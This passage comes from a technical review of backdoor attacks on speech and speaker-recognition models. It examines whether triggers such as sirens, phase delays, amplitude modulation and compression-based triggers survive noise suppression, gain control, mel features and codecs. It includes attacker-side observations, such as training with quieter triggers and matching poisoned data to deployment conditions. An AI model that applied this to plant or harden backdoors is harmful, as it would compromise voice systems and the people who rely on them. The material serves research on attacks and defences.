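| 0.2 seconds | 33.9 | 0.66 |
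| 1 second | 86.9 | 0.13 |
| 3 seconds | 99.8 | 0.002 |

A noise suppressor gradually absorbs a steady tone into its noise estimate and removes almost all of it. A 0.2-second bark ends when the gain has only fallen to about two thirds. Many suppressors stop or slow updates to the noise estimate during speech, which would further protect a bark that overlaps the words, and would also protect a tone that starts mid-sentence. A wailing siren keeps changing frequency, so it may not stay in any one band long enough for the estimate to catch up.

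Neural suppressors depend less on a sound being steady. Developers train them on pairs of noisy and clean speech, and the noises commonly include barks and sirens. The suppressors can therefore remove short sounds that the simple method lets through. They would probably weaken many audible triggers, but there is no known published test that passes an added trigger sound through a current neural suppressor and then into a backdoored speech model.

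### The closest tests of noise suppression

Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, trained a small network to remove triggers from spoken commands. For each frequency band and moment, the network predicts whether to keep or delete the sound. The triggers were random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a 6,000 Hz pulse. (They call the pulse ultrasonic, but people can hear that frequency.)

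The next table gives results for one of their two models on a ten-word task. The last two columns show how often the model recognised the right word after the network processed the recording.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy, triggered recordings | Accuracy, clean recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.34% | 2.27% | 61.09% | 60.44% |
| Environmental sound | 98.76% | 4.11% | 86.98% | 86.39% |
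| 6,000 Hz pulse | 99.10% | 2.66% | 94.07% | 93.90% |

Without this processing, accuracy on clean recordings was about 97%. The network removed the pulse with little damage to the speech because the pulse overlaps with few of the frequencies that matter for speech. Random noise covers all of those frequencies, so removing it also removed much of the speech. Across both models and a second dataset of spoken digits, attack success rates after processing were between 0.35% and 9.38%.

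This shows that suppression can remove an added trigger and leave a working recogniser, but the network had a much easier task than an ordinary suppressor. Xin and Lv trained it on 100 recordings with the same trigger, and used clean recordings so that it would learn what to keep. A suppressor in a phone or browser has not been trained on the attacker's trigger.

They also tried gradual gains, calculated with essentially the Wiener formula, instead of either keeping or deleting sound outright. This preserved more of the speech but also more of the trigger, and the backdoored models responded to what was left. Attack success was higher and accuracy lower than with outright deletion. Ordinary suppressors usually apply gradual gains because abrupt deletion sounds unpleasant, so they may remove less of a trigger than the table suggests.

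Zhou and colleagues tested a Wiener filter against their backdoor, which makes a speech-enhancement model silence clean speech. Filtering the input first reduced the attack success rate from 99.39% to 44.42%, while the model's speech-quality score on noisy recordings fell only from 2.71 to 2.61. The attack adds no sound for the filter to remove, so the filter probably worked by distorting the clean speech enough that it no longer resembled the poisoned examples.

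Noise suppression could also activate this backdoor. Some calls go through one suppressor on the caller's device and another on the server. If the server's suppressor has the backdoor, the one on the device may make noisy speech clean enough to activate it. Zhou and colleagues did not test two suppressors in sequence.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*) made four recent neural noise suppressors output unintelligible speech by adding adversarial noise that listeners generally could not hear. This provides little evidence about whether an ordinary siren or bark would get through.

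### A siren over the speech

Speech detection cannot cut out a trigger that sounds during speech, such as a siren, but noise suppression might weaken it. Yun and colleagues used a siren as the trigger for a backdoor in HuBERT, the general speech model described earlier. They placed it at a random point in each recording, at a tenth of the speech's power (10 decibels below it). The siren raised the word error rate of a recogniser built on the backdoored model from 11.4% to 98.4%. With a clean model, the rate rose only to 14.4%, so the siren itself did little damage. A flute, an oboe and a bark worked about as well, with error rates of 99.7%, 98.5% and 96.0%.

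They did not test noise suppression, but they varied the siren's volume in both training and testing. Each figure below is a word error rate.

| Siren's level in the test | Clean model | Trained with siren at −10 dB | Trained at −15 dB | Trained at −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB below speech | 14.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 88.2% |
| 15 dB below speech | 12.9% | 93.1% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| 20 dB below speech | 12.3% | 53.7% | 82.2% | 93.4% |

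The paper labels the training and test levels the other way round, but only this reading agrees with its other results.

If a suppressor lowered the siren by 10 decibels relative to the speech and changed nothing else, the error rate for the model trained with the louder siren would fall from 98.4% to 53.7%. An attacker who expects this can train with a quieter siren. The model trained that way still had an error rate of 93.4% with the siren 20 decibels below the speech. These figures are only a rough guide, because real suppression removes more of the siren between words than during them.

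As a defence, Yun and colleagues deleted a fixed share of each recording's frames. The results were:

| Frames deleted | Error without siren | Error with siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 39.7% | 99.1% |
| 40% | 83.2% | 99.7% |

The recogniser still handled ordinary speech fairly well with 10% or 20% of the frames removed, so the trigger clearly survived. The 40% result is weak evidence, for the reasons explained earlier.

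Frame deletion removes speech and siren together, so in every remaining frame the siren is as loud relative to the speech as before. Lan and colleagues' "filter" has the same limitation, because it deletes individual samples at random. A noise suppressor instead keeps the frames and tries to change the loudness of the siren relative to the speech.

### Automatic gain control

Automatic gain control raises quiet speech and lowers loud speech to keep the volume steady. Browsers and phones often apply it together with noise suppression. It scales all simultaneous sounds by the same factor, so it doesn't change how loud a siren is relative to speech playing at the same time. But during a pause in the speech, it may turn the volume up and make a quiet trigger louder.

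Triggers that consist of a constant change in volume are the most vulnerable to gain control, but they are also among the least useful to an attacker. Lin and colleagues found that audio language models hardly responded to them even without gain control.

The amplitude-modulation trigger of Cai and colleagues is more effective. It multiplies the speech by a slowly changing factor,

A(t) = 1.15 + 0.85 · sin(2π · 3t/T)

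where T is the length of the recording. Between the factor's extremes of 0.3 and 2.0, the volume changes by about 16.5 decibels. On four speaker-recognition models and two datasets, attack success rates were between about 95% and 98%. Cai and colleagues tested it with neither codecs nor gain control.

How much of the trigger remains depends on how quickly the gain control reacts. For a simple one with a reaction time of τ seconds, the share of the volume change that gets through is roughly

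x / √(1 + x²), with x = 2πτ / C

where C is the length of one rise and fall. In a 12-second recording, C is 4 seconds. A reaction time of 0.1 seconds would reduce the range from 16.5 to about 2.6 decibels, and one of 0.5 seconds to about 10. With a reaction time of 3 seconds, about 16 decibels would remain. In a 3-second recording, the volume changes four times as fast, and a gain control with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds would leave almost all of the trigger.

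Even a range of about 10 decibels might be enough for the trigger to work. When Cai and colleagues limited the factor to between 0.3 and 1.0, a range of 10.5 decibels, the attack still succeeded 83% to 89% of the time on LibriSpeech. But those models had apparently learned the weaker trigger in training. A model trained on the full range might respond less to a flattened version.

Speech detection could damage this trigger too. The trigger lowers the speech by up to about 10 decibels, and a detector that relies on volume might cut some of the quietest parts. Removing pauses would also distort the regular rise and fall in volume.

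Cai and colleagues' second trigger, which they call frequency modulation, is harder to assess because they describe it inconsistently. The trigger varies a control signal between 1 and 4 cycles per second and succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. If it shifts the speech's frequencies, gain control should not affect it. But they also say that it works by simply multiplying the waveform. Multiplying speech by such a slow wave would make its volume pulse several times a second, which only a fast gain control could flatten.

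Cai and colleagues do not say whether the recording device in their loudspeaker test used gain control. If it did, the amplitude trigger has already survived one form of gain control.

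## What is left of a trigger in mel features?

A model that takes mel features can respond to a trigger only if the trigger changes those features. Phase triggers work on these models, often more than 95% of the time, even though they change the timing of some frequencies and mel features describe only strength.

### From 400 samples to 13 numbers

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, standardized one version of the calculation in *Speech Processing, Transmission and Quality Aspects (STQ); Distributed speech recognition* (2003) so that phones could compute the features themselves and send them instead of audio.

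At a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, the software divides the audio into frames of 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds. A new frame starts every 160 samples, or 10 milliseconds, so each frame shares 240 samples with the next. The software boosts the high frequencies, multiplies each frame by a window w that fades out its edges, and pads it with zeros to 512 samples. A Fourier transform then gives

X[k] = Σ w[n] · x[n] · e^(−2πikn/512), summed over n = 0 to 399

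for k = 0 to 256. These are 257 frequencies, 31.25 Hz apart, from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Each X[k] is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, and squaring the magnitude discards the phase:

P[k] = |X[k]|²

Next come the mel bands, spaced on the mel scale:

mel(f) = 2,595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The standard places 23 bands at equal mel distances between 64 and 8,000 Hz. Each band has triangular weights W, which peak at its centre and fall to zero at the centres of the neighbouring bands. The software adds up the weighted energy in each band j and takes the logarithm:

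L[j] = ln( Σ W_j[k] · P[k] )

Whisper and many other recent models stop here. Older systems often add a cosine transform across the bands,

C[i] = Σ L[j] · cos(πi(j − 0.5)/23), summed over j = 1 to 23

and keep C[0] to C[12]. These 13 values are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs.

Aalto University's textbook chapter *Cepstrum and MFCC* and the Kaldi speech toolkit's documentation page *Feature extraction* both use squared magnitudes, as here, while ETSI adds up the magnitudes without squaring them.

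### What each step discards

After the software drops the phase, the magnitudes still contain a lot of information about timing, because the frames overlap and every 160 new samples produce 257 magnitudes. More is lost when the software reduces those 257 values to 23.

The lowest band combines seven of the 257 frequencies, from 64 to about 236 Hz, while the highest combines about 50, from about 6,400 to 8,000 Hz. Suppose a trigger replaces a tone at 6,800 Hz with two tones at 6,700 and 6,900 Hz, each with half the power. All three frequencies lie between the same two band centres, where the weights rise and fall in straight lines, so the energy in both bands stays practically the same. (With ETSI's unsquared magnitudes, the total would rise by about 41%.) With more bands, such a change is less likely to be lost, but the highest of Whisper's 80 bands is still roughly 600 Hz wide.

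Aalto University points out that this smoothing removes pitch, because the bands are too wide to separate the harmonics of a voice. The pitch attack by Cai and colleagues can still work because it multiplies every frequency by 1.33, which also moves the resonances of the mouth and throat. A resonance at 2,500 Hz moves to about 3,300 Hz, more than two bands higher. A trigger that changed only the pitch would lose much more.

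Mel features discard frequencies outside their bands. At a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, the top band reaches the Nyquist frequency, so no higher frequencies are lost. But some front ends stop lower, and ETSI's discards almost everything below 64 Hz.

Because mel features usually take the logarithm of each band's energy, a quiet trigger changes them less when the other sound in its band is louder. If the trigger and background both have an energy of 1, the trigger raises the natural logarithm by 0.69. If the speech in that band has an energy of 1,000, the same trigger raises it by only 0.001. A quiet trigger therefore shows most in pauses and in bands where the speech is weak.

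With MFCCs, the front end also drops the 10 of 23 coefficients that describe rapid alternation from one band to the next. A change in only one band spreads over all the coefficients, and the 13 that remain contain on average 57% of its squared size. Doubling the amplitude adds 1.39 to the logarithm in every band, which changes only C[0] because the cosines for the other coefficients sum to zero. A model that doesn't use C[0] or a separate loudness value therefore cannot respond to a trigger made of volume alone.

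ETSI's standard then compresses the features to 44 bits per frame by replacing pairs of values with the nearest entry in a fixed list. This removes any trigger too weak to change which entry is nearest.

### How a delay shows up in magnitudes

Phase describes timing within a single 25-millisecond frame. If a frequency is delayed enough that its energy moves into the next frame, the magnitudes change too.

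A very short burst of sound is at the centre of frame 2. The table shows how much of its energy passes through each frame's window with no delay and with two different delays.

| Delay | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 millisecond | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 11.9 milliseconds | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

A one-millisecond delay hardly matters, but an 11.9-millisecond delay moves the burst into frame 3. If the filter delays only the frequencies around 4,000 Hz, the start of a "t" appears one frame later in those bands than in the rest, and a model can learn to recognise that mismatch. A steady vowel shows much less of this mismatch because its energy is similar from one frame to the next.

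The longer delay is the one that GDBack produces. Xiong and colleagues built its trigger from ten identical filter sections in a row, each with a pole radius r of 0.9 and a centre of 4,000 Hz. The pole radius determines how sharply the delay concentrates around the centre. In samples, the total delay at frequency f is

τ(f) = 10 · [ (1 − r²)/(1 − 2r·cos(θ − θ_c) + r²) + (1 − r²)/(1 − 2r·cos(θ + θ_c) + r²) ]

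where θ = 2πf/16,000 and θ_c is the same quantity at the centre frequency. At 4,000 Hz, this comes to 10 · (0.19/0.01 + 0.19/3.61), or about 190 samples. Other frequencies have much shorter delays:

| Frequency | Delay in samples | Delay in milliseconds | Share of a frame step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 2 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 3,400 Hz | 32 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 3,800 Hz | 123 | 7.7 | 77% |
| 4,000 Hz | 190 | 11.9 | 119% |

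Only sound within about 120 Hz of the centre frequency is delayed by at least one frame step. In a spectrogram of a three-second recording, which has some 300 frames, a one-frame shift in a narrow frequency range is hard to see. Xiong and colleagues found that the mel spectrograms of triggered recordings looked much like those of the originals, and suggest that inspecting magnitudes misses this trigger. The problem must lie largely in the inspection, since ECAPA-TDNN works from spectral features and still responded to the trigger almost every time.

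### How long the delay has to be

If this explanation is right, delays much shorter than a frame step should fail as triggers. Xiong and colleagues tested one backdoored ECAPA-TDNN with weaker and stronger versions of the filter, changing either the pole radius or the number of sections. The next table combines the two sets of results and orders them by peak delay, calculated with the formula above.

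| Peak delay | Setting changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 ms | radius 0.50 | 0.0% |
| 2.4 ms | 2 sections | 0.6% |
| 3.7 ms | radius 0.70 | 1.9% |
| 4.8 ms | 4 sections | 16.6% |
| 5.7 ms | radius 0.80 | 39.2% |
| 7.1 ms | 6 sections | 67.9% |
| 7.8 ms | radius 0.85 | 85.3% |
| 9.5 ms | 8 sections | 94.4% |
| 11.9 ms | none | 98.7% |
| 14.3 ms | 12 sections | 99.8% |
| 16.7 ms | 14 sections | 99.9% |
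| 24.4 ms | radius 0.95 | 99.7% |
| 61.9 ms | radius 0.98 | 95.7% |

The success rate rises with the peak delay up to about 17 milliseconds, regardless of which setting produced the delay. It passes 50% at around 6 milliseconds, a little over half a frame step. The wrong-trigger test described earlier also fits this pattern. A filter centred on 3,500 Hz delays sound at 4,000 Hz by only 2.7 milliseconds, and the attack almost never worked, as expected from the table.

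Short delays probably failed because too little of the delay reached the features. The model had learned an 11.9-millisecond delay, so it may also have failed to recognise a shorter one. But when Xiong and colleagues trained a new model for each setting and tested it with the matching trigger, a small pole radius or few sections still gave low success rates, while benign accuracy stayed about the same. Changing the centre frequency mattered much less when training and testing matched, so the trigger does not depend on using 4,000 Hz.

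Reverberation also tests the explanation, because echoes scramble the phase of every frequency. With a mild reverberation time of 0.2 seconds, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time and benign accuracy was 83.2%, so the trigger accounts for at least about 79 percentage points of that success rate. The backdoor evidently doesn't depend on the exact phases. At 0.8 seconds, benign accuracy fell to 40.2% and the trigger's minimum contribution fell to about 22 points, which is too little to say how well the trigger survived.

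Even rebuilding a recording from its mel features would not necessarily remove this trigger, because part of the delay is in the features.

### What the phase interventions show

Xiong and colleagues also tried to separate the trigger's phase from its magnitude. They tested 1,000 recordings by speakers other than the target and counted how often ECAPA-TDNN named the target:

| Input | Target predictions |
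|---|---|
| Clean recording | 0.20% |
| Only the phase changed by the trigger | 99.80% |
| Only the magnitude changed by the trigger | 0.30% |
| Trigger applied, then the delay undone | 0.10% |

They conclude that the phase change activates the backdoor. The results support this well as a claim about the waveform, especially the last row, where undoing the delay returned the model to its normal behaviour. The attack therefore does not depend on any other damage from the filter.

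These results don't show that ECAPA-TDNN can detect phase directly. Magnitude can be measured over the whole recording or over a single frame, and GDBack's filter by design leaves the whole-recording magnitudes unchanged. Xiong and colleagues don't say whether they separated phase and magnitude with one transform of the whole recording or frame by frame. If they used one transform, the "magnitude only" version was practically the clean recording and the "phase only" version was practically the triggered one, so the middle two rows would just repeat the results for clean and triggered audio.

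A model that receives only the magnitudes of short frames can respond to a trigger only if the trigger changes those magnitudes. A more informative test would be to compute the features of clean and triggered recordings, swap individual bands between them, and see which swaps change the model's answer.

### PhaseBack and StealthPhase

GDBack adds the same delays to every recording, so the resulting phases still depend on the speech. PhaseBack instead overwrites phases at low frequencies, and StealthPhase overwrites them at high frequencies. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* explains that PhaseBack uses phase because human hearing is insensitive to it.

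Overwriting phases can change magnitudes when the software joins the frames back into a waveform. If frames start every 10 milliseconds, a 125 Hz component completes one and a quarter cycles between frame starts, so its phase naturally advances by a quarter of a cycle from frame to frame. If an attacker gives it the same phase in every frame, neighbouring frames are a quarter of a cycle out of step where they overlap. Two equal copies added this way have only 71% of the amplitude they should have. At 150 Hz, the copies would be half a cycle apart and cancel, while at 100 Hz they would match. The result is a pattern of stronger and weaker frequencies that the front end can measure. The pattern depends on the frame spacing, which Xiong and colleagues do not give for PhaseBack.

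StealthPhase should leave a similar mark, since phases taken from one recording do not fit the magnitudes of another. Its changes span the top eight of ETSI's 23 bands, whereas PhaseBack's fall mostly within the lowest two. PhaseBack therefore depends on a small part of the features, and a front end that ignored frequencies below about 200 Hz would probably remove most of its trigger.

Xiong and colleagues ran all three attacks on unprocessed audio and poisoned 5% of the training data. The table shows attack success rates for LibriSpeech and for VoxCeleb1, a collection of interviews and other media recordings.

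| Attack | Dataset | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseBack | LibriSpeech | 99.12% | 96.75% | 91.33% |
| PhaseBack | VoxCeleb1 | 95.13% | 95.83% | 65.34% |
| StealthPhase | LibriSpeech | 73.87% | 87.71% | 77.32% |
| StealthPhase | VoxCeleb1 | 59.42% | 62.49% | 95.73% |
| GDBack | LibriSpeech | 99.70% | 98.71% | 94.89% |
| GDBack | VoxCeleb1 | 94.66% | 97.82% | 96.24% |

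GDBack was the most consistent, averaging 97.00%, compared with 90.58% for PhaseBack and 76.09% for StealthPhase. StealthPhase also reduced ECAPA-TDNN's benign accuracy on VoxCeleb1 to 67.19%, from 75.09% for a clean model. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that drop.

### Do raw waveforms favour phase triggers?

RawNet3 was not consistently the easiest target for these attacks, even though it takes the waveform, with all its phase information. With VoxCeleb1, PhaseBack did far worse on RawNet3 than on the other two models, and with LibriSpeech it did somewhat worse. StealthPhase did much better on RawNet3 than on the others with VoxCeleb1, but with LibriSpeech it did best on x-vector.

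The models also differ less than the phrase "raw waveform" suggests. *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (2022), which introduced RawNet3, describes its first layer as a bank of learned filters that turns the waveform into a representation of frequencies over time. The network then takes logarithms and normalises the mean, much like a conventional front end. The filters produce complex numbers, so the network presumably reduces them to magnitudes before the logarithm, which would discard phase there too.

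The remaining layers are also closely related. *MR-RawNet* (2024) calls RawNet3 a modified ECAPA-TDNN, and *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020) presents that model as an improved x-vector. RawNet3 differs mainly in that it learns its own frequency bands. Those bands may give little weight to the very low frequencies that PhaseBack changes, though nobody appears to have checked.

An earlier experiment found the opposite ranking. Ye and colleagues tested PhaseBack as a comparison for their Speed Master attack, poisoning 0.6% of the training data. On VoxCeleb1, it succeeded 82.74% of the time on RawNet3 and 69.72% on ECAPA-TDNN. On LibriSpeech, the rates were 88.25% and 82.36%. Ye and colleagues changed six low-frequency bands, while Xiong and colleagues changed five components. Ye and colleagues' VoxCeleb1 models were also much better at recognising ordinary speakers. Either difference could have reversed the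 ranking, as could chance, since there is only one figure for each combination in both experiments.

In Xiong and colleagues' loudspeaker test of GDBack, playback through the air affected RawNet3 most. Its attack success rate fell from 96% to 78%, while x-vector's went from 98.5% to 99%. Fixed spectral features may have helped the trigger here by discarding some of the changes that the room introduced, but this is uncertain without untriggered playback for comparison.

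### A trigger designed in the spectrogram

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack's trigger in the features. They treated a spectrogram, the table of strengths by time and frequency, as a picture and applied a second Fourier transform to it, which split the picture into ripples. They measured how strongly each ripple affected a clean model's output, chose about 5% of the ripples as the trigger, converted them back into sound and added that sound to recordings.

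A pattern drawn in a spectrogram does not come through this conversion exactly. When speech S and trigger T share a frequency, the power is

|S + T|² = |S|² + |T|² + 2|S||T|·cos φ

where φ is the phase difference between them. If the speech has a power of 100 and the trigger a power of 1, the total can be anywhere from 81 to 121. During speech, the trigger may therefore raise or lower the energy depending on how the phases happen to line up. The intended pattern shows clearly only where the speech is weak.

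The trigger's position also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack weakened considerably when the trigger started at a different point than in training, so they placed it at many positions in the poisoned recordings.

Enough of the pattern survived conversion to sound and back into features. The table shows the results for two datasets when the attackers could only poison the training data. The fourth column compares the trigger's power with that of the background noise.

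| Task | Model | Features | Trigger level | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Convolutional network | Spectrogram | −22.1 dB | 99.67% |
| Words | Recurrent network | MFCCs | −10.6 dB | 99.92% |
| Words | ResNet | Spectrogram | −24.8 dB | 99.92% |
| Speakers | DeepSpeaker | Spectrogram | −30.1 dB | 99.82% |
| Speakers | x-vector | MFCCs | −12.1 dB | 98.22% |
| Speakers | ECAPA-TDNN | Spectrogram | −24.6 dB | 99.52% |

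In both tasks, the model that used MFCCs had the loudest trigger. This was also true with another dataset and when the attackers controlled the training, so it held in all eight comparisons. One would expect this if the mel bands and the dropped coefficients remove part of a finely rippled pattern and the attacker has to compensate with volume. However, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the volume of each trigger by hand and did not test whether a quieter one would have worked on the MFCC models.

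The word recordings in the table had a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, so this version of the trigger lies entirely below 8,000 Hz. Converting audio to the usual rate for speech models would not remove it.

Some of the reported trigger levels are implausibly low for the whole trigger. When the attackers controlled the training, the level went down to 95.5 decibels below the noise. Even a detector that knew the exact trigger could gain only about 47 decibels by using all 48,000 samples of a one-second recording, so it could not detect a trigger that quiet in random noise. Zhang and colleagues measured the level over a short stretch, such as the first 0.2 seconds, and the trigger may have been louder elsewhere. Their test with 8-bit audio also suggests a louder trigger. Rounding to 8 bits adds a lot of noise, yet the attack success rate fell only from 98.94% to 98.07%, with benign accuracy at 96.14%.

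Playing the trigger aloud in a real room reduced attack success much more than the digital conversion did. Zhang and colleagues played 200 triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in two offices and a flat, and recorded them with a USB microphone one to two metres away. For the convolutional network, attack success was between 41% and 49.5%, compared with almost 100% on digital files. Adding simulated room echoes to the poisoned recordings raised the success rate to between 80.5% and 90.5%.

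When three people spoke live while the loudspeaker played the trigger separately, the rates were 35% to 41% without simulated echoes and 65.5% to 72% with them. In this setup, the phase difference between speech and trigger varies between utterances, but so do the speaker's distance and loudness, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

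## Does it matter whether the training data was processed too?

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model on unprocessed recordings and processed only the test recordings. Developers often compress, resample or trim their training data as well. The model may then learn a different trigger from the one the attacker planted, or no trigger at all.

Write x for an ordinary recording, T(x) for the same recording with the trigger, and P for the processing. There are three cases:

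| Where processing happens | Poisoned recordings in training | Triggered recordings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Only at use | T(x) | P(T(x)) |
| Only on the training data | P(T(x)) | T(x) |
| On both | P(T(x)) | P(T(x)) |

If the training data is processed, a backdoor can form only if recordings with the trigger still differ from the same recordings without it after processing. Koffas and colleagues used a 21,000 Hz tone as their trigger and upsampled their dataset so that it could contain the tone. Resampling the recordings back to 16,000 Hz removes the tone and makes the two versions identical. If a developer does this to the poisoned files before training, no backdoor forms.

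Processing that removes the trigger from the training data still leaves the false labels. Suppose 5% of each speaker's recordings are labelled as the target and sound no different from the rest. A recording of speaker A still has a 95% chance of being labelled A, so A remains the best guess and accuracy barely changes. But the target is now the most common label in the training set, and the model might choose it more often when recordings are heavily distorted. If the model classifies more untriggered recordings as the target, that therefore doesn't prove a backdoor formed.

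The order of compression and trigger insertion also matters. LibriSpeech consists of clips from MP3 audiobooks, so researchers who use it add their triggers to speech that has already been compressed. Their results therefore don't show whether a trigger survives MP3 compression.

### Processing only at use

A backdoor trained on unprocessed files may not respond to its trigger after processing. Krčo and colleagues trained their Judi Dench backdoor on two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice. They applied the telephone filter only to the test clips, and it nearly disabled the backdoor in one of the three copies of the model. Adding telephone-band copies of the training speech might have made all three rely on cues inside that band, but nobody appears to have tried this.

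Retraining can show whether a trigger has only changed or has stopped working. In the GDBack tests by Xiong and colleagues, retraining restored the attack after a shift in the filter's centre frequency, because the shift had only caused a mismatch between training and test. It did not restore the attack after a large cut in the number of filter sections, which had made the trigger itself too weak.

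The same distinction limits what their resampling test can show. ECAPA-TDNN's benign accuracy fell to about 10% on audio resampled to 8,000 Hz, but the model had trained only on 16,000 Hz audio. A company that serves phone callers would normally train on telephone audio, and its model would probably recognise speakers far better. It is unclear whether GDBack's backdoor would form in such a model, because sampling at 8,000 Hz removes the upper half of the trigger.

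Two audio experiments mentioned earlier suggest that an attacker benefits a lot from matching the training data to the conditions of the later attack. Guo and colleagues made the trigger in their poisoned recordings sound like telephone audio, and their attack then worked almost as well over a real phone call as with direct input. Zhang and colleagues roughly doubled their success rate over a loudspeaker by adding simulated room echoes.

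### Processing only the training data

Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, distributes its recordings as MP3 files. An attacker who contributed poisoned recordings to such a collection could not prevent the compression, but a model trained on the MP3s might later receive uncompressed speech from a microphone.

If compression leaves a weakened trigger in the training files, the model may learn that version and still respond to the full-strength one. Yun and colleagues' siren tests are consistent with this. A model trained with a quiet siren still responded strongly to a louder one, but a model trained with the louder siren responded much less to a quieter one. GDBack showed a similar asymmetry, tolerating extra filter sections better than missing ones.

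Processing that only weakens a trigger may harm the attack less when applied to the training data than when applied to the audio the trained model receives. This may not hold for codecs, which also change a trigger's shape.

The most direct test used images. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) blurred all the training pictures for a traffic-sign classifier, using a trigger they had designed to withstand compression. Blurring removes fine detail much as a low-pass filter removes high frequencies. With a coarse trigger pattern, the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the stronger of two blurs, but with a fine pattern the rate fell from 100% to 80.7%. They do not report benign accuracy for these models, but the results show that a backdoor can form from substantially altered training examples.

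### Compressing everything

Li and colleagues' main experiment compressed all the pictures, with and without triggers, so the model trained on the same kind of trigger that it met later. This match can help the attacker only if the trigger survives compression.

The three image triggers tested are hard to see and usually work well on uncompressed pictures. Compression disabled one almost completely and greatly weakened another. The third, WaNet, which bends the whole picture slightly, still succeeded 72% to 79% of the time on one common type of network. On another, its success rate ranged from 17% to 77%, depending on the dataset.

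The lowest attack success rates may overstate how much of the backdoor's effect remained. FTrojan, the weakest trigger, succeeded 11% to 13% of the time on a ten-class dataset. Each class contains a tenth of the pictures, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10% if the test included pictures from the target class. In a version of the attack that gave each class its own wrong label, where correct answers cannot count as successes, FTrojan succeeded only 1.1% of the time, so its backdoor had probably not formed.

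Li and colleagues then adapted the attacks by controlling which parts of each picture the compressor preserved best. This raised the three triggers' success rates to 87–99% on the first network. A new attack, which uses the uneven compression as the trigger, succeeded almost every time.

The adapted attacks were still sensitive to further processing. Compressing FTrojan's pictures a second time, with JPEG at its default quality, cut the success rate from 89.3% to 17.9%, while benign accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 93.1%. The new attack still succeeded 88.9% to 95.7% of the time, depending on the pattern.

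A trigger prepared for one compressor may also fail with another. Li and colleagues optimised a different trigger for one neural image codec and raised the trigger's success rate from 23.5% to 67.5%. With a second neural codec, the same trigger succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

Much of the reasoning carries over to audio. A codec that removes a quiet trigger from every poisoned recording prevents the backdoor from forming, regardless of how audio is processed when the model is used. WaNet's relative durability also fits the prediction that triggers that alter all of the speech, such as a change of speed, survive compression better than faint added sounds.

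The percentages do not carry over to audio, because the pictures were only 64 pixels wide and the compressors that Li and colleagues used have nothing like a speech codec's model of the voice. An attacker who supplies audio files can choose how to encode them, but usually can't control the codec in a phone call. A service may also decode an uploaded file and compress it again, the step that defeated the adapted FTrojan.

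### When compression is the trigger

Huang and colleagues built their attack on speech classifiers, CBA, around audio compression. CBA makes a different trigger for each recording and refines it by repeated optimisation, so that it works reliably and is hard to notice. (Li and colleagues use the same initials for an unrelated attack on images.)

With this design, the backdoor could activate by accident. Suppose every ordinary training recording is uncompressed, and every poisoned one has been through an MP3 encoder. The simplest rule that fits the data is to assign the attacker's label to any recording with traces of MP3 compression. A customer could then activate the backdoor by uploading an ordinary MP3. Tests on uncompressed files would show normal accuracy and a high attack success rate, but would not reveal the problem.

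CBA's optimisation may give its triggers features that ordinary compression lacks, which would make ordinary compressed audio less likely to activate the backdoor by accident. A researcher could test this by compressing ordinary recordings with several codecs at several bitrates and counting how often the model gives the attacker's label. Testing the trigger's robustness to other processing would not answer the question, because a trigger can survive a lot of processing and still resemble an ordinary MP3.

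Some evidence comes from two image attacks that use compression as the trigger, one from *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* by Duan, Hua and colleagues, and another called ECA. When Li and colleagues also compressed the correctly labelled training pictures, both attacks succeeded only 23% to 31% of the time, because the model could no longer treat compression as a sign of the attacker's label. Duan and colleagues' original method tunes the compressor and the classifier together, but Li and colleagues used a fixed JPEG step instead, so the original might do better.

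Li and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring accidental activation. With the attacker's compression settings but without the original trigger, the three adapted attacks still produced the attacker's label 41% to 48% of the time. The researchers had tried to prevent this by giving ordinary training pictures similar compression patterns, but the patterns evidently still worked as a partial trigger. With neither the trigger nor the attacker's settings, the rate was below 1%, which suggests that ordinary compression did not activate these backdoors.

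Accidental activation can suit an attacker. Krčo and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses ambient noise as its trigger so that the backdoor can activate during regular use. But a backdoor that responds to a common file format would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because users would soon notice the errors.

### Training on degraded copies

Speech developers often add degraded copies of their recordings to the training set, for instance with noise, echoes, a telephone filter or compression, to help the model cope with poor audio. This is called data augmentation. No known published study has tested how codec or telephone-band augmentation affects a backdoored speech model.

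Unlike compressing everything, augmentation keeps the original recordings in the training set. If a developer starts with 10,000 recordings, 500 of them poisoned, and adds one compressed copy of each, the new set has 20,000 recordings, of which 1,000 have the attacker's label. If the trigger survives compression, the model trains on both forms and may learn to recognise both. If compression erases it, the model can still learn the unprocessed trigger from the 500 poisoned originals. Augmentation copies the false labels along with the sound, so the developer may do for the attacker what Guo and colleagues did deliberately.

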